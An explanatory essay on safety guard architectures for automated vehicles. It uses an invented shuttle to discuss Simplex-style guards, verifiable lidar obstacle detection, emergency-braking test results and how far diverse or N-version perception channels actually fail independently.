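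Bloomfield and Rushby criticise both guards for relying on the primary system's world model. They make the same criticism of REDriver, which checks planned movements against Chinese traffic law. The criticism is right about perception, but an action guard is still worth having because planners also make mistakes, especially learned ones. The guard can stop the shuttle from overtaking a cyclist too closely, as long as the cyclist is in the world model.

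### Giving the guard its own perception

The obvious remedy is to give the guard its own world model, as in architecture 5. The guard could have separate sensors, or use the primary system's sensors with different software. Its model could also be simpler. The primary system has to predict what people will do next, so it must distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian and estimate where each is looking. The guard could treat both as objects and keep the shuttle out of a large box around each. Such a guard might well detect the man with the mattress, because it would not need to classify him.

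Bloomfield and Rushby find it intuitive that a simpler model would be more trustworthy, but say that credible assurance for it is hard to provide. They class architecture 5 as unassured because the guard's perception is learned and nothing in the design compares the two models. Disagreement between the guard and the primary system is also a practical problem. If only the guard detects an object in the shuttle's path and it stops the shuttle, it may have prevented a death or mistaken a shadow for an object.

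*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposes a more capable guard. The vehicle has a nominal channel, which does the normal driving, and a safety-supervisor channel with its own sensors and a simplified world model. One part of the supervisor checks the nominal channel and decides when to remove it from control. Another part continuously plans a safe manoeuvre, so that the supervisor is ready to take over at once. A guard that can only brake might stop the vehicle in a tunnel or the fast lane of a motorway, whereas the supervisor could steer it to the side of the road.

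The supervisor's checking part looks for signs that the nominal channel is faulty, such as an error report or a vehicle that is not following its planned path. It also uses the supervisor's sensors to detect dangerous situations in the street, such as driving too close to the vehicle in front. If the estimated risk is above a limit and the nominal channel has not begun a safety manoeuvre, the supervisor takes over. The nominal channel monitors a regular signal from the supervisor. If the signal stops, the nominal channel no longer has a guard and should bring the vehicle to a safe state.

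The supervisor also receives the nominal channel's list of nearby objects, which is useful for finding inconsistencies. But if the supervisor used that list in place of its own observations, the design would have the same weakness as architecture 3.

Törngren and colleagues expect the supervisor to handle hardware breakdowns and design faults in the nominal channel, but they are more cautious about missed pedestrians. They leave open how to divide responsibility for the limits of the nominal channel's perception, and think it reasonable to assume that the supervisor cannot overcome all of them. Simpler and more defensive perception may catch some missed objects, but it may also create new dangers by reacting to objects that are not there. Their work is a position paper, and they had not yet built or tested the design. They prefer transparent, predictable algorithms for the supervisor. If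 its perception needs no machine learning, the supervisor resembles the backup guard in architecture 2. Otherwise, it is closer to architecture 5.

This division of work is also called doer, checker and fallback. The doer drives, the checker judges whether the doer is still safe, and the fallback takes over if it is not. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the pattern as a variation on their own designs, in which the backup guard has separate perception and action parts. The names are a useful reminder that after the checker correctly rejects a plan, the vehicle still needs something safe to do. In the supervisor design, the checker and the fallback share sensors and a world model, so one perception error could mislead both.

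### Learned and conventional driving software in one car

Car makers have begun to sell systems that combine learned driving software with conventional safety software. For the Mercedes-Benz CLA, NVIDIA supplies an "end-to-end" AI system, trained as a whole on data to drive, alongside what it calls a "parallel classical safety stack". The company says the second stack adds redundancy and keeps the car within defined safety limits. NVIDIA later claimed that the car has redundancy across sensing, planning and execution.

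NVIDIA's announcement leaves out most of what a safety engineer would need to place the car among the eight architectures, including what perception the safety stack uses, what happens when the two stacks disagree, and how often either one fails. "Classical" could describe hand-written driving rules that work from a neural network's list of objects. That design would be an action guard, with the weakness described above if the same network also serves the learned driver. The claim of redundant sensing suggests a better design, but two sets of sensors can still feed one world model.

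Press accounts name some of the components but explain little about the mechanism. Turing Post, drawing on an interview with NVIDIA's head of automotive, Ali Kani, calls the learned side Alpamayo and the conventional side Halos. It also points out that NVIDIA uses "Halos" for its entire safety programme, including tools, data sets and inspection, so a statement about Halos may not refer to the guard in the car. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator", which might be the component that chooses between the stacks. The Decoder (2026) describes Halos OS, a later product for driverless vehicles, as a three-tier design that includes a safety stack.

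The CLA has a five-star rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, and NVIDIA says the car's active safety features contributed to it. The rating is evidence that these features help in the programme's tests, but it does not measure how often the guard fails on the demands that the learned driver gets wrong.

These gaps are less serious in the CLA than they would be in the shuttle, because the CLA's system is Level 2 driver assistance. A person has to supervise it and is, in effect, the last guard. But NVIDIA describes the new Mercedes S-Class as having an "L4-ready" architecture that combines end-to-end AI with parallel classical stacks. A Level 4 vehicle has to reach a safe state after a failure without a driver's help, so its makers would have to show which part of the software replaces the driver as the last guard.

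### The designer's choices

A designer who cannot build an assured guard for the original task can change the task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of moving a shuttle to a dedicated, isolated track, where it would no longer need sophisticated learned perception because no other vehicles or pedestrians would share its route. The town would have to pay for fences and would lose a shuttle that stops on ordinary streets. Smaller changes also help. At half its present speed, the invented shuttle would need only about 2 metres for an emergency stop instead of 6, so the radar would have more time to detect an obstacle. Törngren and colleagues warn that too many such restrictions would stop the vehicle from being useful.

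If the task has to stay as it is, the operator can accept a backup guard that intervenes crudely, as in architecture 2 and, in a milder form, architectures 4 and 7. How much protection this provides is disputed. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American government study that sorted 5.9 million human-driver accidents into 37 categories, and a forward-looking brake addresses only some of them. It also doesn't address harm without a collision, as when robotaxis in San Francisco got in the way of emergency crews. But Bloomfield and Rushby also give the opposing argument that, however many ways there are to get into danger, only a few responses are possible in the last second, mainly braking or swerving. A small set of simple guards might therefore be enough, if engineers could show that it always chose the right response.

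The remaining choice is to accept weaker assurance and rely on diverse learned perception without an assured backup, as in architecture 6. That may be reasonable for a hazard with a modest target, such as the shuttle scraping a kerb at walking pace. It would be hard to justify when the hazard is hitting a person and the target is 10⁻⁷.

A real shuttle will probably need a different answer for each hazard. With architecture 7, its radar brake could provide strong assurance against hitting something directly ahead. But the brake would not protect against a car approaching from the side at a junction, so for that hazard the shuttle would have only the weak assurance of architecture 6.

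## Building a guard that does not use learned perception

The shuttle's safety argument now depends heavily on its backup guard, which so far consists of a radar and a braking rule. Engineers often build such guards using a pattern called Simplex, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s.

Simplex pairs a complex controller, which does the whole job well but which nobody can verify, with a simple one that engineers can verify. The simple controller does much less, and may only stop the machine. A switching rule, which must also be verifiable, determines which one is in control.

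If the switching rule waits until the machine is in danger, the simple controller may be unable to prevent an accident. Designers therefore work out the set of recoverable states, from which the simple controller can always keep the machine safe. The complex controller may act only while its next action would leave the machine in that set. Otherwise the simple controller takes over. A machine that starts in a recoverable state then remains in one whatever the complex controller does, so the complex controller can be a neural network. This assumes that any equipment the two controllers share, such as the brakes, works.

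### The easy case: a drone in a fixed block of airspace

Suppose a drone with a learned controller is flying at 15 metres per second towards the edge of its permitted airspace, or geofence. The simple controller needs one second to take over and can then slow the drone at 3 metres per second squared. The drone will travel 15 metres before it starts to slow and another 37.5 metres before it stops. The guard must therefore switch controllers at least 52.5 metres from the boundary, or 57.5 metres if the measured position could be wrong by 5 metres. A guard that waited until the drone was 20 metres away would act too late to keep it inside, even if it detected the problem correctly.

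The guard needs only the drone's position and speed, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that many robots can have a similar "virtual cage". But the cage does not protect against hazards inside it, such as a collision with another aircraft.

Aviation already has guidance for such guards. ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring a complex function at design time. A safety monitor checks the function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function is working incorrectly or driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor must disengage it and start a recovery function. The guard's own components must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment demands. Proving this is still demanding, but the proof covers a much smaller piece of equipment. The standard's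 examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a system for avoiding collisions with the ground.

### Asking only whether something is there

The shuttle's guard has to detect obstacles as well as measure the shuttle's own position. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues, including Sha, set out to do this with lidar and no machine learning (2022). They began with four fatal collisions under automated control that had public investigation reports. In three, the vehicle had failed to detect a truck, a trailer or a roadside crash cushion. The fourth was the Uber collision, in which the pedestrian's label kept changing. Four cases are a small sample, and a missed detection was not necessarily the cause of each crash, but they gave the team a reason to concentrate on cases where the primary system leaves an obstacle out of its world model.

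A guard against that fault does not need most of the information that the primary system has to compute. It needs the distance to the obstacle and the line on the road that the shuttle must not cross, but not the type of object. The obstacle's height matters only if the shuttle might fit underneath. If a wall completely hides a car, the guard can ignore the car, because stopping for the wall is enough.

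If the guard overestimates the distance to an obstacle, the shuttle may hit it, whereas an underestimate makes the shuttle brake early. The guard therefore needs a strict limit on overestimates, which Bansal and colleagues set at 10 centimetres plus 5% of the true distance.

### How the detection guarantee works

The team used an existing algorithm called Depth Clustering. A rotating lidar has a vertical stack of lasers, each fixed at a different angle. For each direction, the algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which must land on the road, and works upwards, calculating the slope of the line between each return and the next. The slope is zero on a flat road and 90 degrees on an upright surface, where one return is directly above another. The algorithm marks an obstacle when the slope changes by more than a threshold, which the team set at 10 degrees.

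This rule is simple enough to allow a proof. Suppose two neighbouring beams hit an upright obstacle. The slope is zero on the road, takes some intermediate value between the last road return and the first obstacle return, and is 90 degrees on the obstacle. Whatever the intermediate value, at least one of the two changes in slope must be 45 degrees or more, so the algorithm must mark the obstacle. If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm marks it only when the line up from the last road return is steeper than 10 degrees.

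The beams spread out with distance. In the lidar that the robotaxi company Waymo used for its public data set, 64 beams cover 20 degrees, so neighbouring beams are on average about 17 centimetres apart at 30 metres and 42 centimetres apart at 75 metres. A distant obstacle therefore has to be taller to be sure of catching enough beams. The exact minimum height rises and falls as individual beams clear the obstacle, so the team drew a straight line above all the peaks. This gives the condition for guaranteed detection:

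$$y \ge kx + b$$

Here y is the obstacle's height and x is its distance. The constants k and b depend on the lidar's beam angles, its mounting height and the algorithm's threshold. The group first derived this kind of bound in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022).

Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.1 metres for the shuttle. The guard is then certain to detect an obstacle 40 centimetres tall at 30 metres, but it is certain to detect a person lying in the road, perhaps 25 centimetres high, only within 15 metres. These values are invented and cautious. For Waymo's lidar, Bansal and colleagues calculated a minimum detectable height of less than half a metre at every distance up to 75 metres.

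*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the method from road vehicles to an air taxi. In this version, an obstacle's surface must be too large to fit between the beams, and two consecutive returns from it guarantee detection.

### From detection distance to speed limit

A guaranteed detection distance implies a maximum safe speed. Suppose the shuttle must stop for anything at least 40 centimetres tall, so it has 30 metres. Its lidar guard takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, less harshly than the radar brake. At speed v, the shuttle travels 0.5v metres before braking and v²/8 metres while braking. Solving 0.5v + v²/8 = 30 gives a maximum of about 13.6 metres per second, or 49 kilometres an hour. In general, for a detection distance D, a reaction time L and a deceleration a, the limit is

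$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

At its permitted speed of 25 kilometres an hour, the shuttle needs 9.5 metres to stop. The guard is certain to detect the person lying in the road at 15 metres, so the shuttle could stop in time.

The same arithmetic provides much weaker protection if a learned detector supplies the distance. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory robot that stops when a person comes too close. The minimum separation allows for the signal delay and one and a half times the robot's braking distance. But a learned detector locates the person, so someone it misses can walk into the stop zone without stopping the robot.

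### What the guard does about a missed obstacle

In Perception Simplex, the guard runs alongside ordinary driving software and compares the obstacles that each detects. If both detect an obstacle, the guard takes no action. If only the guard detects it and the vehicle could hit it within the time needed to stop, the guard brakes. The guard also limits the vehicle's speed.

Bansal and colleagues illustrate an odd consequence of this with a deer that jumps into the road. The guard brakes while the primary system fails to detect the deer. Once the primary system detects it, the guard releases the brakes, even if the vehicle then hits the deer, because hitting the deer may avoid a worse collision with another vehicle and the guard can't determine whether it would. But the primary system may instead have made a bad plan. The guard protects only against missed obstacles, so the shuttle would still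 need an action guard.

The mathematical guarantee is narrower still, covering only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The man carrying a mattress across the road is doing neither. The guard would probably brake for him, but the theorem does not guarantee that the shuttle will stop in time. A child who runs out from behind a parked van is an even clearer exception.

### Tests in simulation and on recorded driving

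Bansal and colleagues tested the whole arrangement by putting a simulated car on a road with a stationary vehicle ahead and deleting that vehicle from the primary system's list. They did 2,400 runs, ten for each combination of eight starting speeds, ten starting distances and three configurations. One configuration had no guard, one had the guard and the deleted obstacle, and one braked from the first moment to show the best result that braking could achieve.

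The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but its 32 beams were so widely spaced that it was guaranteed to detect the back of a car, assumed to be 75 centimetres tall, only up to about 21 metres away. The resulting speed limit was 17.71 metres per second, about 64 kilometres an hour. Below this starting speed, the guard avoided a collision in every case where immediate braking did. At higher speeds it had more collisions than immediate braking, as the theory allows.

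The calculation used a reaction time of 0.01 seconds, which looks too short. In the team's own worst-case timings, obstacle detection took 38 milliseconds and the rest of the fault handling took 10. Using the total of 48 milliseconds lowers the limit to about 17.4 metres per second. Adding a tenth of a second for the next lidar sweep would lower it to about 16.7. The correction is modest, but a guarantee has to use the worst case. A real vehicle's brakes also take time to build up pressure.

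The simulation is good evidence that the software implements the mathematics, but much weaker evidence about real streets, because the simulated lidar meets conditions that a real one may not. So the team also ran the detection algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's recordings. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision and were not too close for the method. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected and flagged the other 163 as possible misses. The team inspected those by hand and concluded that the algorithm had missed nothing. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a vehicle that the algorithm had detected but split into two boxes.

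That is encouraging, but it does not amount to 7,565 successful demands, because the same object appears in many frames. All ten cases of the split vehicle, for example, came from consecutive frames. Sixteen scenes contain far fewer independent demands than the 3,000 needed to support even a pfd of 10⁻³.

The proof also leaves out the later steps of the algorithm. It covers the step that separates obstacles from the road, but not those that then group returns into objects and filter out noise. These later steps reduce false alarms, but a filter that removes false obstacles might also remove a real one. Bansal and colleagues leave this extension of the proof to future work.

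### Conditions that break the guarantee

The lidar must receive a return from every solid surface it hits within range. Smoke, dust, rain and fog can prevent this, as can very absorbent, reflective or transparent surfaces. Bansal and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the lidar's range, based on how strongly the air weakens the beam. With typical values, haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth.

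A 75-metre lidar would then reach only 7.5 metres in haze. The shuttle's maximum safe speed would fall to 6 metres per second, about 22 kilometres an hour, which is below its normal limit. In dense fog the range would be 75 centimetres, but the lowest beam on Waymo's vehicle meets the road 6.7 metres away, so the algorithm would not receive the road return it starts from. The shuttle is not permitted to run in fog, but its operator still needs a reliable way to know when the air is no longer clear enough.

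Even on a clear day, a guard that uses only the roof lidar cannot see obstacles within the same 6.7 metres. Bansal and colleagues excluded 5,194 labelled obstacles from their Waymo test because they were closer than this, and suggest mounting additional sensors low on the vehicle. The blind zone matters a great deal when a child is standing in front of a shuttle that is about to leave a stop, but hardly at all for a stationary object that the shuttle detected earlier while moving.

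Width is a smaller problem. An obstacle must be about 17 centimetres wide at 75 metres, or about 7 centimetres wide at 30 metres, to guarantee that a beam hits it. At any distance, the lidar can miss a thin sheet that is exactly edge-on to it.

### Synergistic Simplex: letting the guard use learned information

A guard that ignores lanes will sometimes stop for an obstacle that the vehicle would have passed safely. It also responds to every real danger by stopping. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce both problems by passing information both ways between the guard and the primary system.

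When the guard finds a missed obstacle, it can first send the obstacle's location to the planner and request a new plan. If the new plan passes the guard's check, the vehicle follows it; otherwise the guard brakes. Replanning does not weaken the guard, because the guard checks the new plan as strictly as the old one and can still stop the vehicle. But replanning takes time, so the guard must request the new plan early enough to leave time for braking.

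Passing information the other way is more controversial. The primary system uses learned perception to locate the lanes and sends their positions to the guard. The guard then brakes for a missed obstacle in the vehicle's lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores one farther away. Safety standards normally prohibit a guard from using unverified information like this.

Bansal and colleagues argue that the guard may use the lane detector's output if the lane detector is independent of the obstacle detector. They draw the software as a graph, with an arrow from each component to any component that depends on it. Two components are independent if no path of arrows leads from one to the other. Their theorem states that if the obstacle detector fails and the lane detector is correct, the failure cannot make the vehicle behave unsafely. The guard may not use information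 from a component on which the obstacle detector depends, such as a shared image-processing stage, because one fault there could make both the detector and the guard fail.

In the CARLA simulator, the team put a parked obstacle in the next lane and made the primary system miss it. The original Perception Simplex guard completed the route in only one of ten runs, because it usually stopped. A version with lane information completed seven. The driving software without a guard completed all ten, taking about 10.5 seconds per run, compared with about 15 for the successful guarded runs. When the obstacle was in the vehicle's own lane, the unguarded software hit it every time, while both guarded versions always stopped safely.

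The team tested the request for a new plan separately, in the nuPlan simulator, because the driving software in CARLA could not accept such requests. The vehicle completed 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet shown the two exchanges working together in one vehicle. The CARLA tests took place in clear daylight with no other traffic.

### Does the theorem justify trusting the lane detector?

The theorem follows from its assumptions, but it depends most heavily on the assumption that the lane detector is correct. Bansal and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that any safe vehicle needs both lane detection and brakes, and that the original guard already relied on working brakes. However, engineers can assure brakes by conventional methods, while this lane detector is part of the learned software that the guard is supposed to protect against.

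The effect of a wrong lane estimate appears in the team's own formulas. Suppose both detectors fail. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error makes the vehicle unsafe directly, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so if no guard intervenes, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the guard. The original Perception Simplex leaves a risk of f₁. With learned lane information the risk becomes

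$$f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$$

If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the risk rises from 10% to about 51%. With no guard it would be 91%. If a lane error always misled the guard (f₃ = 1), the guard would give no protection in these cases. The design also introduces a new failure mode, because a lane error can now place a missed pedestrian in the next lane, where the guard only releases the accelerator. The original guard would have braked. Bansal and colleagues nevertheless describe the increase as marginal and say that their design introduces no new failure modes.

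How much this matters depends on how often the two detectors fail together, which the team's definition of independence does not determine. In their CARLA tests, one end-to-end model produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. The two outputs count as independent because no arrow leads from one to the other, but low sun or a fault in any shared part of the model could corrupt both. The rule against using a shared stage directly does not prevent this, because a fault there can still reach the guard through the lane detector. The team also assumed correct lanes in the experiments, so the results do not show how the guard behaves when the lanes are wrong.

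For the shuttle, even statistical independence might not be enough. If the primary system missed one obstacle in 1,000 and the lane detector independently placed one in 1,000 in the wrong lane, both errors would occur together on one demand in a million, which is ten times the shuttle's target. A surveyed map and conventional navigation would be a better source of lane information on a fixed route. The guard would still have to allow for position errors and, because this theorem also assumes stationary obstacles, for a cyclist who moves across from the next lane.

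### Emergency braking in ordinary cars

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the closest thing to such a guard that many drivers already have. It gives some idea of how simple braking guards perform outside research software, although some AEB systems use learned perception and their makers do not offer a proof like the one above.

For *Braking Bad* (2022), the American motoring organisation AAA tested four cars five times each at each speed. At 30 miles an hour, the cars avoided a stationary vehicle ahead in 17 of 20 runs. At 40, they avoided it in only 6 of 20, though they reduced the impact speed by 62% in the runs that ended in a crash. Higher speed leaves less time to react, and the braking distance at 40 is almost 80% longer than at 30.

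The cars did much worse with crossing traffic. AAA drove them towards a vehicle crossing their path and, in a separate test, turned them left in front of an oncoming one. They crashed in every run, and AAA reports that the systems neither warned the driver nor slowed the car. MotorBiscuit's *AAA Tests Reveal Limitations of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* gives the speeds as 30 miles an hour for the crossing test and only 10 for the turn, so high speed alone cannot explain the failures. According to AAA, these two types of crash caused 39.2% of deaths in collisions between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020, excluding cases where the striking vehicle had first lost traction or left the road.

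These results are for 2022 cars, and newer systems may do better. Bloomfield and Rushby report that an American rule will require AEB on all new cars and light trucks by September 2029, to a higher standard than the voluntary one that the tested systems followed. But the crossing tests involved moving vehicles, which the Perception Simplex guarantee also does not cover. At a junction, an emergency stop could leave the shuttle in the path of the car it was meant to avoid.

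### A different guard for each set of conditions

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest Architecture 8 as a remedy. It has a separate backup guard for each micro-ODD, or narrow set of conditions. For example, the guard for slow traffic might use radar and emergency braking. The guard for motorways could use cameras with conventional image processing to look farther ahead, and could adjust the vehicle's speed instead of stopping it.

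The shuttle's fixed loop is a favourable place to try this. An invented set of guards might look like this:

| Condition | Guard | How the selector recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| Open street in clear air | Roof lidar, with braking at 4 metres per second squared | Position on a surveyed map |
| Leaving a stop | Low sensors that prevent movement until the first 7 metres are clear | Position and zero speed |
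| Entering a junction | Side-facing radar that keeps the shuttle at the line while traffic approaches | Position on the map |
| Haze | Roof lidar, with a lower speed limit | A visibility sensor |

Each guard now has a simpler job, but the protection also depends on the selector that chooses between them. Suppose every guard has a pfd of 1 in 10,000 in its own conditions and gives no protection outside them. If the selector chooses wrongly on one demand in 1,000, the combined pfd is about 1.1 in 1,000, and improving the guards will hardly change it. The selector therefore needs at least as much assurance as the guards.

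Bloomfield and Rushby think the selector's task may be simple enough to perform without machine learning, or with learned components that engineers can credibly show to be trustworthy. That seems plausible for the shuttle where the choice depends on position, because the problem is then much like the drone's geofence. The selector must activate the junction guard while the shuttle can still stop at the line. At 25 kilometres an hour, with a possible position error of 2 metres, it must do so at least 11.5 metres before the line.

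Haze is harder to handle because it has no mapped boundary and can be thicker around the next corner. When the visibility reading is uncertain, the selector can apply the lower speed limit, which slows the service. But if the sensor wrongly reports clear air, the shuttle will travel too fast for its lidar guard to guarantee a stop.

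## Making perception channels different from one another

The lidar guard's guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The shuttle still depends mainly on learned perception to avoid a cyclist who cuts across its path, which is why architectures 6 and 7 add a second perception system. The second system helps only on demands where the first fails. If both learned from the same photographs, both will probably fail on a scene missing from those photographs.

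Designers therefore look for causes that could defeat both channels, and choose differences that remove them. For the shuttle, the main options are these:

| What differs | Example | Shared cause it removes | Shared cause that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor physics | A camera in one channel, radar and lidar in the other | Glare and darkness, which affect mainly the camera | Heavy rain, or a child hidden behind a van |
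| Training data and labels | Separate recordings, annotators and instructions | Gaps and mistakes in one data set | Scenes too rare to appear in either |
| Network design | Two different types of neural network | Weaknesses of one design | Whatever both learned from the same data |
| Development tools | Different training software | A bug in one set of tools | A bug in a library that both sets use |
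| Teams | Separate developers, and independent testers | One team's misunderstandings | An ambiguous requirement that both teams receive |
| Question asked | "What is it?" and "Is anything there?" | Objects that fit no category | Objects that neither sensor can detect |

### How much each difference helps

A camera records light from the scene, so low sun can wash out its image. Lidar supplies its own light, and radar uses radio waves, which pass through fog far better than light. But sensors with different physics can still have the same blind spot. On the golf cart that Bloomfield and colleagues tested in a laboratory, the lidar was meant partly to cover the camera's blind spot. In some tests it failed to detect an obstacle there or measured the distance wrongly, and the team had to move the obstacle before the lidar would detect it.

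In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) compared several of the other differences using pairs of small networks. They trained each pair to recognise handwritten letters, or animals and vehicles in small photographs, and measured the correlation between the two networks' errors. A correlation of 0 means that one network's errors give no information about the other's, and 1 means that both fail on exactly the same images.

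Errors in pairs of networks with the same training data, design and method of setting the initial weights had a correlation of 0.71 on letters and 0.73 on photographs. Changing the design or the initial weights made almost no difference. Giving each network its own training data lowered the correlation to about 0.58 on letters and 0.66 on photographs, but also made the networks less accurate (66% instead of 72% on photographs). In another test, networks received views of three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation more effectively, but the errors were still far from independent.

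The team also tried to train the networks for independence directly, by penalising each one for repeating its partner's wrong answers. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the networks less accurate. A network can avoid sharing its partner's mistakes by making more of its own, which does not make the system safer.

These networks are far simpler than the shuttle's, so the order of the results is more useful than the exact figures. Still, the correlation was worryingly high, at about 0.99 even with separate training data, on the one-eighth of photographs where a pair was most confident. When such a pair is wrong, the vehicle gets no warning from low confidence or disagreement.

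Conventional software has a longer record of using separate teams and tools. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program. The programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, using five coding tools, 23 language models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed an entry test, and the team ran those programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

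Many of the programs contained the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. The mistake is easy to make in this task, and changing the tool, the model or the language did not remove it. In 81 of the 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different programming languages, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

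Perception teams also share a task description. If the town asks two suppliers to detect "pedestrians" and does not mention wheelchairs, both may leave them out. Giving the second channel a different task, such as detecting whether anything solid occupies the road, addresses this more directly. Like the simpler guard in architecture 5, this channel would not need to classify the man with the mattress to detect him. The new task also needs different labels, because annotators mark occupied space instead of looking for objects in listed categories.

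### Causes that survive

Weather and dirt can degrade several sensors at once. Heavy rain blurs the camera's image and weakens the lidar's returns, and mud can cover both sensors if they are mounted close together.

Shared labels are harder to notice. Two suppliers may record their own images of the town but both follow a labelling rule that counts a person on a mobility scooter as a vehicle. If they use the same automatic labelling tool, its mistakes can enter both training sets. Developers who use the camera's detections to label the lidar data train the lidar channel to miss what the camera missed.

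Developers often adapt a network that someone else has trained on a large collection of images. Two channels built from the same pretrained network can therefore inherit the same gaps, even if their later training has nothing in common. As with the EPR's two computer platforms, the designer has to check each product's history as well as its supplier's name.

Separate data collection also does little to cover very rare scenes. If a scene occurs on one demand in a million and two suppliers each record 100,000 demands, the probability that both data sets lack the scene is about 82%. Finally, an attack designed to cause errors in one network may also cause errors in another.

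### How ensembles and N-version machine learning work

An ensemble is a group of models that do the same task and whose outputs the software combines. Developers could build one for the shuttle's object detector as follows:

1. They train several models. In a method called bagging, they train the models in parallel on different samples of the data. In boosting, they train one model after another, and each new model concentrates on the cases that the earlier ones found difficult.
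2. They run every model on each new camera image.
3. They match the outputs, so that three boxes around the same cyclist count as one object.
4. They combine the matched outputs into one answer, for example by a vote.

N-version machine learning follows the same steps as ensemble learning but puts more emphasis on reliability. The name comes from N-version programming, in which several teams each write a version of the same program and a vote among the versions masks individual faults. Developers usually build an ensemble to raise average accuracy, whereas the designer of an N-version system looks for versions that fail on different demands. The designer may also give the versions different inputs, and may let the system withhold an answer when they disagree.

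*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (2025) recommends varying the type of model, the training data or the initial weights, and attributes the success of ensembles to "models that make independent errors". The measurements by Gottschalk and colleagues do not support the claim that the errors are independent, especially for models that differ only in their initial weights.

Machine-learning research on this approach goes back to at least the 1990s, when work on character recognition cited by Bloomfield and colleagues found that it matters whether versions give the same wrong answer or different ones. If the wrong answers differ, the disagreement at least shows that something is wrong. In the project that produced the golf cart, Bloomfield's team also built an ensemble for a radio-controlled model car. One network detected whether the car was on a straight or a corner, then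 selected one of two specialist networks to set the steering angle. The team reported a significant improvement over a single network in offline tests, but gave no figures. The first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist, a weakness shared by the selector for the shuttle's backup guards. Only one specialist handled each image, so the other could not correct its mistakes.

In 2019, Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba proposed N-version machine learning for safety-critical systems. He suggested measuring how often at least one version is right, and how often all of them are. Two later studies from his group show what the approach can gain on driving-related tasks.

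### Three networks for traffic signs

In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) combined three networks of different designs (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0). They trained all three on the same collection of German traffic signs, so the networks differed in design but not in training data.

The team rated the danger of every possible confusion between signs. They rated misreading a 30 km/h limit as 80 as severe, and mistaking a pedestrian crossing for a school crossing as harmless. They used half of the 12,630 test images to measure how dangerous each network's errors were, and gave more weight to the safer networks. On the other half, the software multiplied each network's probabilities by its weight, added up the results for each sign, and chose the sign with the highest total. The team later repeated the test with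 a new random division of the images.

| System | Accuracy, first division | Severe errors | Accuracy, second division | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single network (EfficientNetB0) | 98.13% | 17 | 98.16% | 16 |
| Simple majority vote | 97.88% | 17 | 97.89% | 16 |
| Weighted probabilities | 98.40% | 11 | 98.35% | 14 |

On the first division, weighting the probabilities prevented about 17 of the best network's 118 errors. On the second, it prevented about 12, and severe errors fell only from 16 to 14. The improvement is real but small, and the reduction in severe errors is uncertain because the counts are low.

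A simple majority vote did worse than the best network alone. The two weaker networks could outvote it, and when all three disagreed, the system used the answer from AlexNet, the weakest. Weighting can also remove the redundancy. EfficientNetB0 had a weight of 0.573, so it would always outvote the other two together in a weighted vote on final answers. On the second division, such a vote scored exactly the same as EfficientNetB0 alone.

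About 100 errors remained on the first division even with weighted probabilities. Gao and colleagues do not report how many of those signs all three networks misread, although that number would show how much the different designs helped.

### Seven detectors on simulated streets

The shuttle has to locate objects in a street as well as classify them. Nagao and Machida (2026) studied this task in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, using 2,000 images per camera from the CARLA driving simulator, which supplies the correct position of every object. They began with five detectors of different designs (YOLOv8n, RT-DETR, RetinaNet, FCOS and SSD) and later added two more from the YOLO family.

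Their conventional measure was mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a detector finds objects accurately with few false alarms. The best single detector, RetinaNet, scored 0.588. The best vote used four detectors, required at least two to agree, and scored 0.609. When the team added the weakest detector, SSD, as a fifth, the corresponding majority vote scored 0.559, which was lower than RetinaNet alone.

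Nagao and Machida also measured how often every version was wrong about the same object, counting missed objects, wrong classes and shared false alarms as errors. No voting rule can correct these joint errors.

| Versions | Objects on which all were wrong |
|---|---|
| YOLOv8n alone | 19.4% |
| Three YOLO detectors | 13.1% |
| YOLOv8n with five cameras | 9.7% |
| RT-DETR, FCOS and SSD (the best three) | 5.4% |
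| All five original detectors | 4.4% |

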